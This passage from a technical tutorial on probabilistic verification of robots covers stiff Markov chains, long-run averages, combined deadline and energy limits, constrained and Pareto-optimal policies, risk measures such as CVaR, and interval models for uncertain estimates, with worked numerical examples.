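The number of steps grows with the highest rate in the model, even if few events occur at that rate. If the field robot recovered in one second instead of a quarter of an hour, q would have to be 3,600 per hour, and a deadline of one hour would need about 3,600 steps instead of 4. In nearly all of those steps, a working robot would keep working. Engineers call models with such widely different rates *stiff*. The control system described earlier has sensors that last a month and a processor that reboots in 30 seconds. Computing its state after 30 days takes at least 86,400 steps on average, although only about 60 faults and reboots and a few sensor failures occur in that time.

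The Poisson weights can be calculated quickly. Fox and Glynn (1988), in *Computing Poisson Probabilities*, gave an algorithm whose work grows only with the square root of the Poisson mean, because almost all the weight lies near the mean. With a mean of 86,400, a few thousand weights are enough. But to reach them, the software still has to carry out the multiplications for some 85,000 earlier steps whose weights are negligible. *Multi-step Uniformization with Steady-State Detection in Nonstationary M/M/s Queuing Systems* (2014) notes that skipping the early weights therefore saves little unless there is a faster way to compute the first state distribution whose weight is not negligible.

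*Steady-state detection* can shorten the computation. Once further steps no longer change the distribution, the software stops multiplying and uses the last distribution for all remaining terms. This works well when the deadline is long after the system has settled. In a stiff model, however, the distribution can change so slowly that it looks settled, and a careless test can then stop the computation too early, as in value iteration.

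Other methods avoid taking the steps one by one:

- Krylov methods approximate the effect of the matrix exponential on the starting distribution with a much smaller matrix. Dulat, Katoen and Nguyen, in *Model Checking Markov Chains Using Krylov Subspace Methods*, added one to the model checker MRMC because uniformisation, though efficient on mildly stiff chains, slows down severely on stiff ones.
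- A random deadline can replace the fixed one. *Efficient Transient Analysis of Markovian Models Using a Block Reduction Approach* improves a method that uses an Erlang distribution, the sum of several equal exponential phases. Each phase requires solving one set of linear equations, whose size does not depend on the rates. For the field robot's probability of being lost within an hour, one phase gives 0.0182, ten give 0.0218 and a hundred give 0.0223.
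- Fast adaptive uniformisation adjusts the rate as it goes and ignores states with negligible probability. Dannenberg, Hahn and Kwiatkowska (2014), in *Computing Cumulative Rewards using Fast Adaptive Uniformisation*, extended it to accumulated costs and implemented it in PRISM.

Changing the model is often simpler. If recovery takes one second, the engineer can delete the recovering state, let a fault lead straight back to work, and add the energy of an average recovery to the 5 Wh. This lowers the highest rate from 3,600 to 2 per hour and changes the probability of being lost within an hour by less than 0.00001. The engineer can then no longer use the model to study the recoveries themselves.

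### Long-run averages

The long-run probability of a state is also the share of time a system spends there if it keeps running. Parker (2011) computes it in *Continuous-time Markov chains* by equating the rate of leaving each state with the rate of entering it. These *balance equations*, together with the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, have a unique solution if every state can reach every other.

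The field robot as defined so far always stops. Suppose that it instead starts a new job as soon as it finishes one, and that a crew needs 10 hours on average to find a lost robot and put it back to work. Write w, r and l for the long-run probabilities of working, recovering and lost. Then

- 1 · w = 4 · r
- 0.04 · w = 0.1 · l
- w + r + l = 1

and the solution is w = 0.606, r = 0.152 and l = 0.242. The robot gets lost on 4% of its jobs but spends 24% of its time lost, because each loss lasts so much longer than a job. It completes 0.96 × 0.606 = 0.58 jobs per hour and uses 69.7 W on average, including the one-off costs of faults.

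If the chain can end up in more than one group of states that it cannot leave, its long-run probabilities depend on where it starts. Parker's method finds these groups, solves the balance equations within each, and multiplies the results by the probability of reaching that group. In the original model, done and lost are each a group of one state, so their long-run probabilities are 0.96 and 0.04.

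For large models, the software solves the balance equations iteratively, so it needs a stopping rule. The known remainder of the deadline series cannot be used for this.

### A deadline and an energy limit together

Suppose the field robot has to finish within one hour and use at most 80 Wh. It meets the deadline with probability 0.536 and finishes within the energy limit, regardless of time, with probability 0.484. The probability of meeting both limits is 0.479. Multiplying the two separate probabilities gives 0.259, which is far too low because quick missions also tend to use less energy.

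To obtain this figure, we can sort missions by their number of faults. A mission with k faults that ends in completion has k + 1 stints of work and k recoveries. It meets both limits if the total working time W and the total recovery time R, in hours, satisfy

W + R ≤ 1 and 100W + 40R + 5k ≤ 80.

Both totals have known distributions, so each k gives an integral, and cases with more than four faults contribute almost nothing. Software can do the same for other models by listing possible sequences of states and dropping the improbable ones, but the number of sequences grows quickly with the deadline and the number of states. The alternative is to divide time and energy into small units and track the probability of every combination. Halving the unit size roughly quadruples the number of combinations.

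The probability of meeting an energy limit with no deadline is much easier to compute if all costs build up continuously over time. Dividing each state's outgoing rates by its power draw gives a chain in which time is measured in watt-hours instead of hours. If the 5 Wh cost per fault is left out, uniformisation of this chain gives a probability of 0.498 of finishing on 80 Wh. The fault costs, which are added all at once, lower the probability to 0.484. States with no power draw need separate treatment because the chain can spend time in them without using any energy.

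The cost of a given move may also be random. Muhammad (2020), in *Algorithms for Reachability Problems on Stochastic Markov Reward Models*, considers a robot that leaves its charging station to inspect a series of objects, using uncertain amounts of time and energy on each move. One could compute the probability that it runs out of energy on the way by recording energy and time in the state, but this needs too much memory in complicated models. Muhammad instead computes the distribution of the accumulated cost in a discrete-time chain. The method handles one cost, or several independent ones, but has no general solution when costs are correlated, as a robot's time and energy usually are.

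### When choices return

In a continuous-time MDP, each available action has its own set of rates. If the property has no deadline or budget, an embedded MDP replaces the embedded chain, and the methods of the previous section apply. Each action's time cost is the mean time spent in the state under that action.

Deadlines make the best action depend on the time left. Suppose the field robot can hurry while it works, which doubles its rate of completion from 0.96 to 1.92 per hour but raises its rate of loss from 0.04 to 0.36. Faults are as frequent as before. Let V be the highest probability of finishing in time from the working state. An extra completion gains 1 − V and an extra loss costs V, so hurrying pays if

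0.96 · (1 − V) > 0.32 · V, that is, if V < 0.75.

The robot should work normally while V is above 0.75. V falls to 0.75 when 1.26 hours (about 76 minutes) remain, and from then on the robot should hurry. For a three-hour deadline, this policy succeeds with probability 0.904, compared with 0.868 for always working normally and 0.836 for always hurrying.

The simple form of this policy is typical. Rabe and Schewe (2010), in *Finite Optimal Control for Time-Bounded Reachability in CTMDPs and Continuous-Time Markov Games*, proved that an optimal policy always exists for deadline problems, settling a question that had been open for half a century. They also showed that this policy can be deterministic, depend only on the current state and the time left, and change its choices at finitely many moments. The result extends to games between two players with opposite aims.

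An agent without a clock can still count its steps, which gives it some information about how much time has passed. According to *Optimal Time-Abstract Schedulers for CTMDPs and Markov Games* (2010), optimal policies exist for such agents too. If all actions have the same total rate, the best policy needs to count only a finite number of steps, after which it can choose actions based on the current state alone.

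Finding the best policy takes more computation than evaluating a chain. A simple method divides the time into short slices, assumes at most one event in each, and works backwards from the deadline, choosing the best action for every slice. If no state has a total rate above λ, the probability of two or more events in a slice of length δ is at most (λδ)²/2. With n slices up to a deadline t, the total error is at most (λt)²/(2n). For the hurrying robot, λ is 4 per hour and t is 3 hours, so the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.001 with 72,000 slices. For the fixed policy of always working normally, uniformisation achieves the same precision in 24 steps. *Continuous-Time Markov Decisions based on Partial Exploration* (2018) reduces the computation by building only part of the state space.

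With an energy budget, the policy also depends on how much energy is left. *Maximal Cost-Bounded Reachability Probability on Continuous-Time Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that, when several costs are limited, some optimal policy depends only on the current state and how much of each budget remains. A robot that stores this policy as a table needs an entry for each combination of state, time left and energy left, at a resolution the engineer chooses.

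*Markov automata* separate choices from delays. In some states the agent acts immediately, with random results, and in others it waits for an exponentially distributed time. This makes it easier to build a large model from components, because a decision by one component takes no time and does not compete with delays in other components.

The separation also determines when the agent decides. If the field robot chooses between normal and fast work in an immediate state before each stint, it must keep that pace until the stint ends. The policy that switches with 76 minutes left requires the robot to be able to change pace mid-stint. Rabe and Schewe call the first kind of policy early and the second late, and they use immediate states to represent early decisions in a model that otherwise allows late ones. If the real robot can choose its pace only at the start of a stint, a late-decision model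 may give a success rate that the robot cannot reach.

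## Trading cost against risk

If the corridor robot always chooses long, it crashes on 2% of its missions and uses 8 units of energy on average. If it always chooses short, it uses 2.5 units on average but crashes on 12.5% of its missions. A crash limit of 5% rules out always choosing short but lets the robot choose it some of the time. The engineer wants to know how much energy this can save.

### A penalty for crashing

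The simplest method adds a penalty D to the energy of every mission that ends in a crash and minimises the expected total. That total is 2.5 + 0.125D for always short and 8 + 0.02D for always long. The two are equal when

D = 5.5 / 0.105 ≈ 52.4.

The short route is optimal below this value and the long route above it. With a penalty of 52, the robot therefore crashes on 12.5% of its missions, and with a penalty of 53, on 2%. At the break-even value, every policy has the same total, including those that switch routes or choose at random, so the software may return any of them. No penalty makes a policy that crashes on about 5% of missions the only optimal one.

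Penalties work well when a crash has a real price, such as a repair bill. They also suit designers who can adjust the weights and inspect the results, as the developers of ACAS X did. If the requirement is a limit on probability, it is better to state the limit directly.

### A limit as a constraint

Let x be the expected number of short tries in a mission and y the expected number of long ones. The robot starts at the start state once and returns there after 20% of short tries and 50% of long ones, so x + y = 1 + 0.2x + 0.5y. A mission can crash only once, so the expected number of crashes is also the probability of a crash. This gives a linear program:

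- minimise 2x + 4y
- subject to 0.8x + 0.5y = 1
- and 0.1x + 0.01y ≤ 0.05, with x and y at least 0.

The solution is x = 0.357 and y = 1.429, with an expected energy of 6.43. To turn this solution into a policy, we divide each count by the total for the state. The robot should choose short with probability 0.357 / 1.786 = 0.2 at every try. With this policy, it uses 20% less energy than if it always chose long, and its crash probability is exactly 0.05.

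Forejt and colleagues give the general linear program, which has a variable for each state-action pair, an equation for each state and an inequality for each limit. Finding the lowest-cost policy within the limits takes about as much work as checking whether any policy meets them. With a single limit, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, because a corner of the feasible region has no more non-zero variables than the program has constraints.

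Forejt and colleagues minimised the energy use of a disk drive under limits on the average queue length and the number of lost requests. When the drive is asleep with a full queue and no new requests arriving, the resulting controller keeps it asleep with probability 0.973 and wakes it with probability 0.027.

### The Pareto curve

A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy improves one quantity without making another worse. The *Pareto curve* contains the results of all such policies, so it shows what each possible limit would cost. For the corridor robot, some of its points are:

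| Crash limit | Least expected energy | Chance of short at each try | Least energy without randomising | Policy without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8.00 | 0 | 8.00 | always long |
| 0.03 | 7.48 | 0.06 | 7.66 | long four times, then short |
| 0.05 | 6.43 | 0.20 | 6.625 | long twice, then short |
| 0.08 | 4.86 | 0.45 | 5.25 | long once, then short |
| 0.10 | 3.81 | 0.67 | 5.25 | long once, then short |
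| 0.125 | 2.50 | 1 | 2.50 | always short |

Each extra percentage point of crash risk saves 0.524 units of energy. This slope of the curve is the break-even penalty of 52.4, expressed per percentage point. An engineer can use the slope to judge whether a slightly different limit would be worthwhile, which a single optimal value does not show.

The corridor robot's curve is one straight line because the robot has only one state with a choice. In larger models with objectives of this kind, the curve has corners joined by straight edges. According to *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008), each corner is the optimum for some weighted sum of the objectives, and a policy without memory or randomness can reach it. Optimizing with a penalty can therefore find the corners, but reaching the points between them requires mixing policies. The number of corners can grow faster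 than any polynomial in the size of the model.

Software usually builds the curve step by step. It solves the problem for two sets of weights to find two corners, then solves it again with weights that give both corners the same weighted sum. This either finds a better point between them or shows that the line joining them is part of the curve. The user can stop once the remaining gaps are small enough.

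### Is it acceptable to randomise safety?

The robot can also randomise once, before the mission, committing to short with probability 2/7 and to long with probability 5/7. It then crashes with probability 0.05 and uses 6.43 units on average, as before. But 2 missions in 7 have a crash risk of 12.5%, two and a half times the limit. Someone working in the corridor on such a day could reasonably object that the average over other days does not protect them.

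The first reply is that everyone faces the same 5% risk before the toss. This is true, but it is of little use to an operator who sees the result and sends the robot out anyway. A better reply is that the same averages allow much smaller differences between missions:

| How the robot chooses | Crash probability | Expected energy | Risk of individual missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One toss: always short or always long | 0.05 | 6.43 | 2 in 7 leave at 12.5%, the rest at 2% |
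| One toss: long once or long twice, then short | 0.05 | 6.43 | 1 in 7 leave at 7.25%, the rest at 4.6% |
| A toss before each try | 0.05 | 6.43 | all leave at 5%, and the first toss puts 1 in 5 at 11% |
| No toss: long twice, then short | 0.046 | 6.625 | all leave at 4.6% |

The last row shows that avoiding randomness raises the cost by only 0.2 units here, or 3%. However, the risk is still unequal. A quarter of the missions in that row return to the start twice, because of bad luck in the corridor rather than a coin toss, and each of those then faces a 12.5% chance of crashing.

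The minimum cost depends on when the limit has to hold. If it must hold for every mission after a single toss at the start, each plan in the mixture has to meet it, so the best choice is the lowest-cost plan that does, at 6.625. If the remaining risk must stay within 5% after every decision, the robot can never choose short, and the cost rises to 8. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for limits that apply at every step. Mixing an unsafe action with a safe one brings the average within the limit at that step, but the runs that took the unsafe action violate the limit at the next step.

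In *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (2019), Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues point out that random behaviour is hard to reproduce when debugging, that medical users often dislike it, and that all copies of a product should have the same design. A mixture that sits exactly on the limit also exceeds that limit if the real crash probabilities are even slightly higher than the model's.

With a fixed number of objectives, the general problem can be solved in polynomial time. Delgrange and colleagues prove that it becomes NP-complete, even for two objectives, if the policy may use neither randomness nor memory. This is because the software must then pick exactly one action per state, and the number of combinations in their test models often exceeded 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Their implementation in Storm still approximated the Pareto curves of models with tens of thousands of states. For the corridor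 robot, the only such policy within the 5% limit always chooses the long option, so allowing a little memory improves the result by 1.375 units.

Main and Randour (2025) show in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* that, if all the expected values are finite, a single random choice among deterministic policies at the start can achieve any combination of expected values that some policy achieves. The mixture needs at most one more policy than there are quantities. They also show that randomness has no benefit when the objectives have a strict order of priority. An engineer who wants the lowest possible crash probability first, and low energy use only as a tie-breaker, can therefore use a single deterministic policy.

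### A rover that switches off its localisation

*Resource-Performance Trade-off Analysis for Mobile Robot Design* (Lahijanian, Svorenova and colleagues, 2016) applies these methods to robots that can switch off the cameras they use to locate themselves. Switching the cameras off saves energy, but the robot drifts from its path and may hit something or miss its target. The robot follows a fixed list of waypoints and decides at each one whether to use the cameras. Each state of the MDP records the current waypoint and the waypoint at which the robot last had an accurate position estimate. This keeps the models small, with at most about 1,500 state-action pairs in the paper's first example, which is simulated.

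They also computed a Pareto curve for a real planetary rover crossing a cluttered meeting room. These are the schedules on it for which every rover that avoids a collision also reaches the target:

| Collision probability | Expected energy | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always on) | 8,792 J | none |
| 0.005 | 7,215 J | 18% |
| 0.010 | 6,713 J | 24% |
| 0.045 | 5,970 J | 32% |

Raising the collision risk from 0 to 0.5% saves 1,577 J, but raising it from 0.5% to 1% saves only another 502 J. A designer who prefers the 1% schedule to the 0.5% one therefore values avoiding a collision at less than 502 / 0.005 ≈ 100,000 J, the energy of about 11 missions with localisation always on. That would be a strangely low value for an expensive rover on another planet.

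In the simulated example, always leaving localisation on was not Pareto-optimal, because on an open route a schedule that switched it on only where needed also reached the target without collisions and used 76% less energy. Localisation itself accounted for only 16% of the original energy. Most of the saving came from a shorter mission, because the controller waits at each waypoint for the position estimate to settle when localisation is on. The reported power figures imply that the mission shrank from about 436 seconds to 121. The schedule would probably save much less with a controller that did not wait.

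Averages from 500 simulated runs per schedule were within 3% of the computed values. Lahijanian and colleagues then drove the real rover with localisation always on and with the 1% schedule. These drives showed that the schedule works on the hardware, but confirming a collision probability of 1% would take hundreds of drives.

### What the worst missions cost

A mission can use much more energy than the average. If the corridor robot always chooses long, its first four tries all lead back to the start with probability 0.5⁴ = 6.25%. Such missions use more than 16 units, twice the overall average of 8. They use 24 units on average, the 16 from the first four tries plus another 8.

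The earlier question about a robot with 8 units of battery is an example of *cost-bounded reachability*, which asks for the highest probability of reaching the goal within a budget. Let p(b) be this probability with b units left. Then

p(b) = max(0.7 + 0.2 · p(b − 2), 0.49 + 0.5 · p(b − 4)),

where the robot can take only actions it can afford. Starting from p(0) = 0, the values are:

| Budget | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
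|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.700 | 0.840 | 0.868 | 0.910 | 0.924 | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.963 |

Conversely, a *quantile* query finds the smallest budget that gives a required probability. For a probability of 0.95, that budget is 14 units. The software finds it by raising the budget until the probability is high enough. It should first compute the highest probability achievable with no budget limit, here 0.98, because no finite budget reaches that value and a search for it or anything higher would never end.

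For a fixed policy, a quantile of the cost is also called the *value at risk*. With always long, the value at risk for the worst 6.25% is 16 units. This number ignores what happens beyond it. If those missions cost ten times as much, it would still be 16. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst share t of missions. If v is the value at risk and X the cost, then

CVaR = v + E[max(X − v, 0)] / t,

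which for always long gives 16 + (0.0625 × 8) / 0.0625 = 24. As t rises to 1, CVaR approaches the ordinary mean, and as t falls to 0, it approaches the worst case.

CVaR can distinguish policies with similar averages. With the earlier damage cost of 50 per crash, always short and always long have almost the same expected total of energy and damage. Averaged over the worst 5% of missions, the total is 53 for always short and 40 for always long. The worst 5% on the short route are all crashes, but only 2% of missions on the long route crash, so the rest of its worst 5% are slow but successful.

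In *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path*, Meggendorfer (2022) explains how to compute CVaR, the expected cost of the worst share t of runs, exactly. For a Markov chain, the method follows the distribution forward until at most a share t of runs is unfinished, then adds their expected remaining cost. An MDP is harder because the best action can depend on the cost so far. For each state and budget, Meggendorfer's value iteration stores a small Pareto curve of the trade-off between the probability of finishing within the budget and the expected cost beyond it. The iteration stops when the budget exceeds the best CVaR found.

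| Quantity to optimise | What the computation must track | Worst-case effort |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost, with a fixed number of limits on averages | the state | polynomial |
| Probability of success within a budget | the state and the budget left | exponential in the number of digits of the budget |
| Quantile | the same, for rising budgets | the same, with the answer in place of the budget |
| CVaR | a trade-off curve for each state and budget | exponential in the size of the model |

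Computing a risk measure need not take as long as the worst-case bound suggests. Meggendorfer's prototype computed the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), here the average cost over the worst 10% of runs, in 3 seconds on a network protocol with 138,130 states, about as long as computing the mean. On a robot grid with 12,796 states it took 221 seconds, compared with 15 for the mean. An alternative based on linear programming ran for over an hour on the grid and ran out of memory on the protocol. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2018) also studied policies that must meet limits on the mean, a quantile and CVaR together.

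### Recent work on risk measures

CVaR is difficult to work with mainly because the CVaR of a state cannot be calculated from the CVaRs of its successors. If all the bad runs pass through one successor, the others should not count at all. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 is about ways around this problem.

One approach keeps the accumulated cost in the state, as above. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) shows that for a class of risk measures on the total cost over a limited number of steps, the best policy then needs no randomness and no other memory. Another approach tracks the share of bad outcomes still to be considered. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives an example in which a policy based on that share would have to take three different actions in the same situation to be optimal for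 three starting levels of risk. The engineer therefore cannot compute one such policy and reuse it for every starting level.

A third approach is to measure risk at each step. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) applies CVaR to the cost of each step, which leaves an ordinary MDP over the agent's beliefs that existing planners can solve. This helps when an agent is unsure of its state and therefore of what its next action will cost. It would not help the corridor robot, because its long tries always cost 4 units. The result would be the mean of 8, which does not reflect the missions that average 24.

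*Entropic risk* avoids the problem by weighting expensive runs exponentially. For a cost X it is (1/γ) · ln E[e^(γX)], where a larger γ means more caution. For always long, it is 10.8 units at γ = 0.1 and infinite for any γ from 0.173 upwards, because the weights then grow at least as fast as the probabilities shrink. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that, under fairly general assumptions, the entropic risk measures, with the mean and the worst case as their limits, are the only ones that depend solely on the distribution of the total cost and can be computed step by step. However, γ has no obvious meaning to an engineer, so *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) computes the best policies for a range of γ and uses them as candidates for optimising CVaR, a quantile or the probability of passing a threshold. Its inventory example had only 20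 candidates. The best candidate is an approximation, since the true optimum may lie outside the set.

Researchers have also extended risk measures to other models and uses. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) proves that checking a limit on CVaR or entropic risk is decidable for agents with incomplete information and uncertain probabilities, provided the number of steps is bounded. *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025) gives an algorithm that plans routes for planetary rovers by finding the policy with the lowest CVaR. In *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025), Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues give an algorithm for a measure meant to reflect how people actually weigh risks.

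If a model is too large for any of these methods but its policy is fixed, simulation can estimate the tail. In *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) added quantiles and CVaR to the simulator MODES, using a bound on the error of the whole estimated distribution. With k runs and 95% confidence, the estimated cumulative probability is off by at most √(ln 40 / 2k) at every point, which is 0.043 for 1,000 runs. They tested it on a model with 17 billion states, where 1,000 runs placed the 30% quantile between 10 and 11. Their CVaR averages the lowest outcomes, which suits rewards. For costs, the worst outcomes are the highest, and the bound gives no finite upper limit on their average unless the engineer knows the largest possible cost, because after 1,000 runs up to 4.3% of the probability could still lie on arbitrarily high costs.

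## Estimating the numbers and allowing for their uncertainty

So far we have treated every probability and rate as exact. But engineers have to estimate these numbers, and a small error can reverse the verdict on whether an agent meets a requirement. They can allow for this by giving each number a range and computing the best and worst results that the ranges permit.

### Counts, simulators, experts and error tables

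The most direct way to estimate a probability is to divide the number of times an event happened by the number of tries. If a robot crashed once in 100 tries at the long route, the estimated probability of a crash is 0.01. For a rate, the engineer divides the number of events by the time the robot spent in the state where those events can happen. If the field robot was lost once in 100 hours of work, its estimated loss rate is 0.01 per hour. Hours of recovery don't count, because the model has no transition from recovering to lost.

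A simulator can produce thousands of tries with little effort, including crashes that nobody would want to cause in the real corridor. More runs reduce the sampling error, but they don't correct for differences between the simulator and the corridor or reveal errors in the model's structure, such as a missing state.

Engineers ask experts about events that nobody has seen yet, and experts usually find it easier to give a range than a single number. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also uses ranges. A level 1 safety function fails between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 of the times it is needed, and a level 2 function fails between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.

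The probabilities for cameras and other sensors come from error tables, which list how often the perception software gives each answer in each true situation. Suppose a person detector missed 20 of 1,000 people in a test. The model then needs one variable for whether a person is in the corridor and another for what the detector reports. When a person is there, the detector reports "clear" with probability 0.02. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) models a robot that helps people put on a coat while a classifier judges whether they are comfortable. The classifier has one probability of being right when the person is comfortable and another when the person is not. A single accuracy figure would depend on how many uncomfortable people the test included.

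Error tables can mislead when the robot looks at the same person several times, because the looks are not independent, as with repeated checks of the locked door described earlier. With a miss rate of 0.02, three independent looks would all miss the person with probability 0.02³, or 8 in a million, but a detector that misses someone in dark clothing will probably miss them again. The engineer can sample the detector's result once per encounter instead of once per image, or record the cause of the miss in the model's state.

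### How far to trust a count

One crash in 100 tries is weak evidence about the crash probability. The Clopper–Pearson method turns such a count into an interval that contains the true probability in at least 95% of repeated experiments. The upper end is the crash probability at which 100 tries would have a 2.5% chance of producing at most one crash. The lower end is the crash probability at which 100 tries would have a 2.5% chance of producing at least one. Here, the interval runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. If the robot always chooses long and returns to the start with probability 0.5, its mission risk is twice the crash probability of a try, so it could be as low as 0.05% or as high as 10.9%. The data are therefore consistent with a risk far below the 5% limit or more than twice that limit.

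Engineers can also work backwards from the limit. A mission risk of 5% allows a crash probability of 0.025 per try. To support this with 95% confidence, n tries without a crash must be unlikely for any robot that exceeds it:

0.975ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n = 119.

If one try ends in a crash, the number needed rises to 188. A limit of 0.1% per mission would take 5,990 tries without a crash, so testers rarely establish very low risks by counting alone.

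The usual textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unsafe for rare events. For one crash in 100 trials, it runs from −1.0% to 3.0%, which includes impossible negative crash rates and leaves out plausible rates above 3.0%. If no crashes are observed, the interval has zero width.

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) recommends methods whose coverage holds for every true probability. Clopper–Pearson is one of them. Another is the Okamoto bound, often called Hoeffding's bound, which gives a margin of

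ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2k)

for k tries and an error chance of δ. It is easy to use for planning, because the margin does not depend on the outcome. For a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence, it requires 18,445 tries. It is also wasteful for rare events, since with 100 tries the margin is 0.136, and the interval for one crash stretches up to 14.6%. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the Clopper–Pearson interval always lies inside the Hoeffding one.

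When a model has many estimated numbers, all their intervals must be right at once. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) requires this when it builds models from observed transitions. The simplest method is to divide the permitted error among the intervals. With 1,000 transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval must hold with 99.995% confidence. The number of crash-free tries in the example above rises only from 119 to 392, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of intervals. Similar sample bounds apply to chains learned from the recorded runs of language-model agents.

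These intervals assume that the tester fixed the number of tries in advance. If the tester checks the result after every try and stops as soon as it looks good, the true confidence is lower than stated. *Confidence sequences* are wider but remain valid however often the tester checks.

### Updating a rate during operation

Before the first test, an engineer often has an estimate from an earlier model of the robot or from an expert. Bayesian methods combine this estimate with new observations. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues describe such methods for the rates of a CTMC in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023).

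The standard method represents the earlier belief about a rate as a Gamma distribution. The engineer chooses its mean λ₀ and decides how many hours of observation, t₀, the belief is worth. After n events in t further hours, the new mean is

λ = (t₀λ₀ + n) / (t₀ + t).

Suppose the engineer starts with the field robot's loss rate of 0.04 per hour and gives it the same weight as 50 hours of observation. The robot then gets lost once in 100 hours of work. The new estimate is (50 × 0.04 + 1) / 150 = 0.02 per hour, an average that gives one third of the weight to the old rate of 0.04 and two thirds to the observed rate of 0.01.

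With this rate, the probability that a mission ends in a loss falls from 0.04 to 0.02/0.98, or about 0.020. The updated distribution still puts 95% of its weight between 0.004 and 0.048 per hour, so the loss probability could be as high as 4.8%.

The choice of 50 hours is hard to defend, and two experts might well choose differently. Zhao and colleagues therefore allow a range for each of the two prior numbers and compute the lowest and highest result. If the earlier rate could be anything from 0.02 to 0.06 and be worth anything from 25 to 100 hours, one loss in 100 hours gives a new estimate between

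(25 × 0.02 + 1) / 125 = 0.012 and (100 × 0.06 + 1) / 200 = 0.035.

The range narrows as observations accumulate. If the prior was badly wrong and the expert trusted it strongly, correcting it can take a long time.

Some events happen at most once, such as the loss of the robot or the completion of a difficult task. Until such an event happens, the only data are the hours that passed without it, so the estimate of its rate depends heavily on the shape of the prior. For these events, Zhao and colleagues ask the expert only for statements such as "I am 90% sure that the loss rate is at most 0.01 per hour". Many priors fit such a statement, and the estimator bounds the rate estimate over all of them.

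For that statement, their formula gives an upper bound of 0.051 per hour after one hour without a loss, 0.0145 after 10 hours and 0.0111 after 100. The bound then stays at 0.0111 however long the robot runs. Because the expert's statement does not exclude a rate of exactly 0.01, more hours without a loss cannot lower the bound below 0.01. To establish a lower rate, the engineer needs a more precise statement from the expert or an ordinary confidence interval.

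### Models with ranges

An interval MDP gives every transition a lower and an upper bound instead of a single probability. Any choice within the bounds is allowed, as long as the probabilities of each action add up to 1. The literature calls the imaginary opponent who makes this choice *nature*. For the lowest crash probability that a policy can guarantee, the Bellman equation gets a second optimisation inside the first:

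x_s = minₐ max_p Σ_s′ p(s′) · x_s′,

where p ranges over all distributions allowed for action a in state s. This is the *robust Bellman equation*. Replacing max with min gives the result under the most favourable probabilities.

The inner maximum is easy to find. Suppose that each time the corridor robot tries the short route, it returns to the start with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, reaches the goal with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and crashes with a probability between 0.05 and 0.15. The software starts with the lower bounds, which add up to 0.75, and distributes the remaining 0.25 to the worst outcomes first. It raises the crash probability to its limit of 0.15, then adds the remaining 0.15 to the probability of returning to the start, which becomes 0.25. The probability of reaching the goal stays at 0.6. If the robot always chooses the short route, its worst-case crash probability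 x satisfies x = 0.15 + 0.25x, so x = 0.2.

The worst case for energy is a different distribution, in which the probability of returning to the start is 0.3. The probability of a crash on the same attempt is then at most 0.1, so the two worst cases cannot occur together, and an engineer who adds them up overstates the danger.

The rest of this example fixes the chance of staying at the start at 0.2 for short and 0.5 for long. Only the crash probabilities vary, from 0.05 to 0.15 for short and from 0.005 to 0.02 for long. Observing 10 crashes in 1,000 tries of the long route would give roughly the range used for long. Always choosing long is now the safest policy in the worst case, with a crash probability of 0.04, the solution of x = min(0.15 + 0.2x, 0.02 + 0.5x).

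The previous section found a lower-cost policy within the 5% limit, which chooses short with probability 0.2 at every try. In the worst case, a try under this policy ends in a crash with probability 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.046 and ends the mission, by a crash or otherwise, with probability 0.56. The mission's crash probability is therefore 0.046/0.56 = 0.082, which exceeds the 5% limit.

The highest crash probabilities are the worst case for every policy here, so the engineer can put them into the linear program from the previous section. Its solution chooses short with probability 0.043 and uses 7.63 units of energy:

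| Policy | Best case | Original numbers | Worst case | Expected energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always long | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 8.00 |
| short with probability 0.043 | 0.014 | 0.027 | 0.050 | 7.63 |
| long four times, then short | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.049 | 7.66 |
| short with probability 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.082 | 6.43 |
| always short | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.188 | 2.50 |

Uncertainty about the crash probabilities thus raises the energy needed per mission by 1.2 units, from 6.43 to 7.63. An operator with many missions ahead can compare this increase with the cost of further test runs, which would narrow the ranges. Randomising now saves only 0.03 units compared with a fixed plan of four long tries followed by short ones.

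Solving an interval MDP takes only a little more work than solving an ordinary one. In the 2024 survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Badings and colleagues report that PRISM and Storm both support basic checks of interval MDPs. They add that policy iteration seems to be preferred for models with ranges because it solves the inner problem less often than value iteration, but no large comparison had yet confirmed this.

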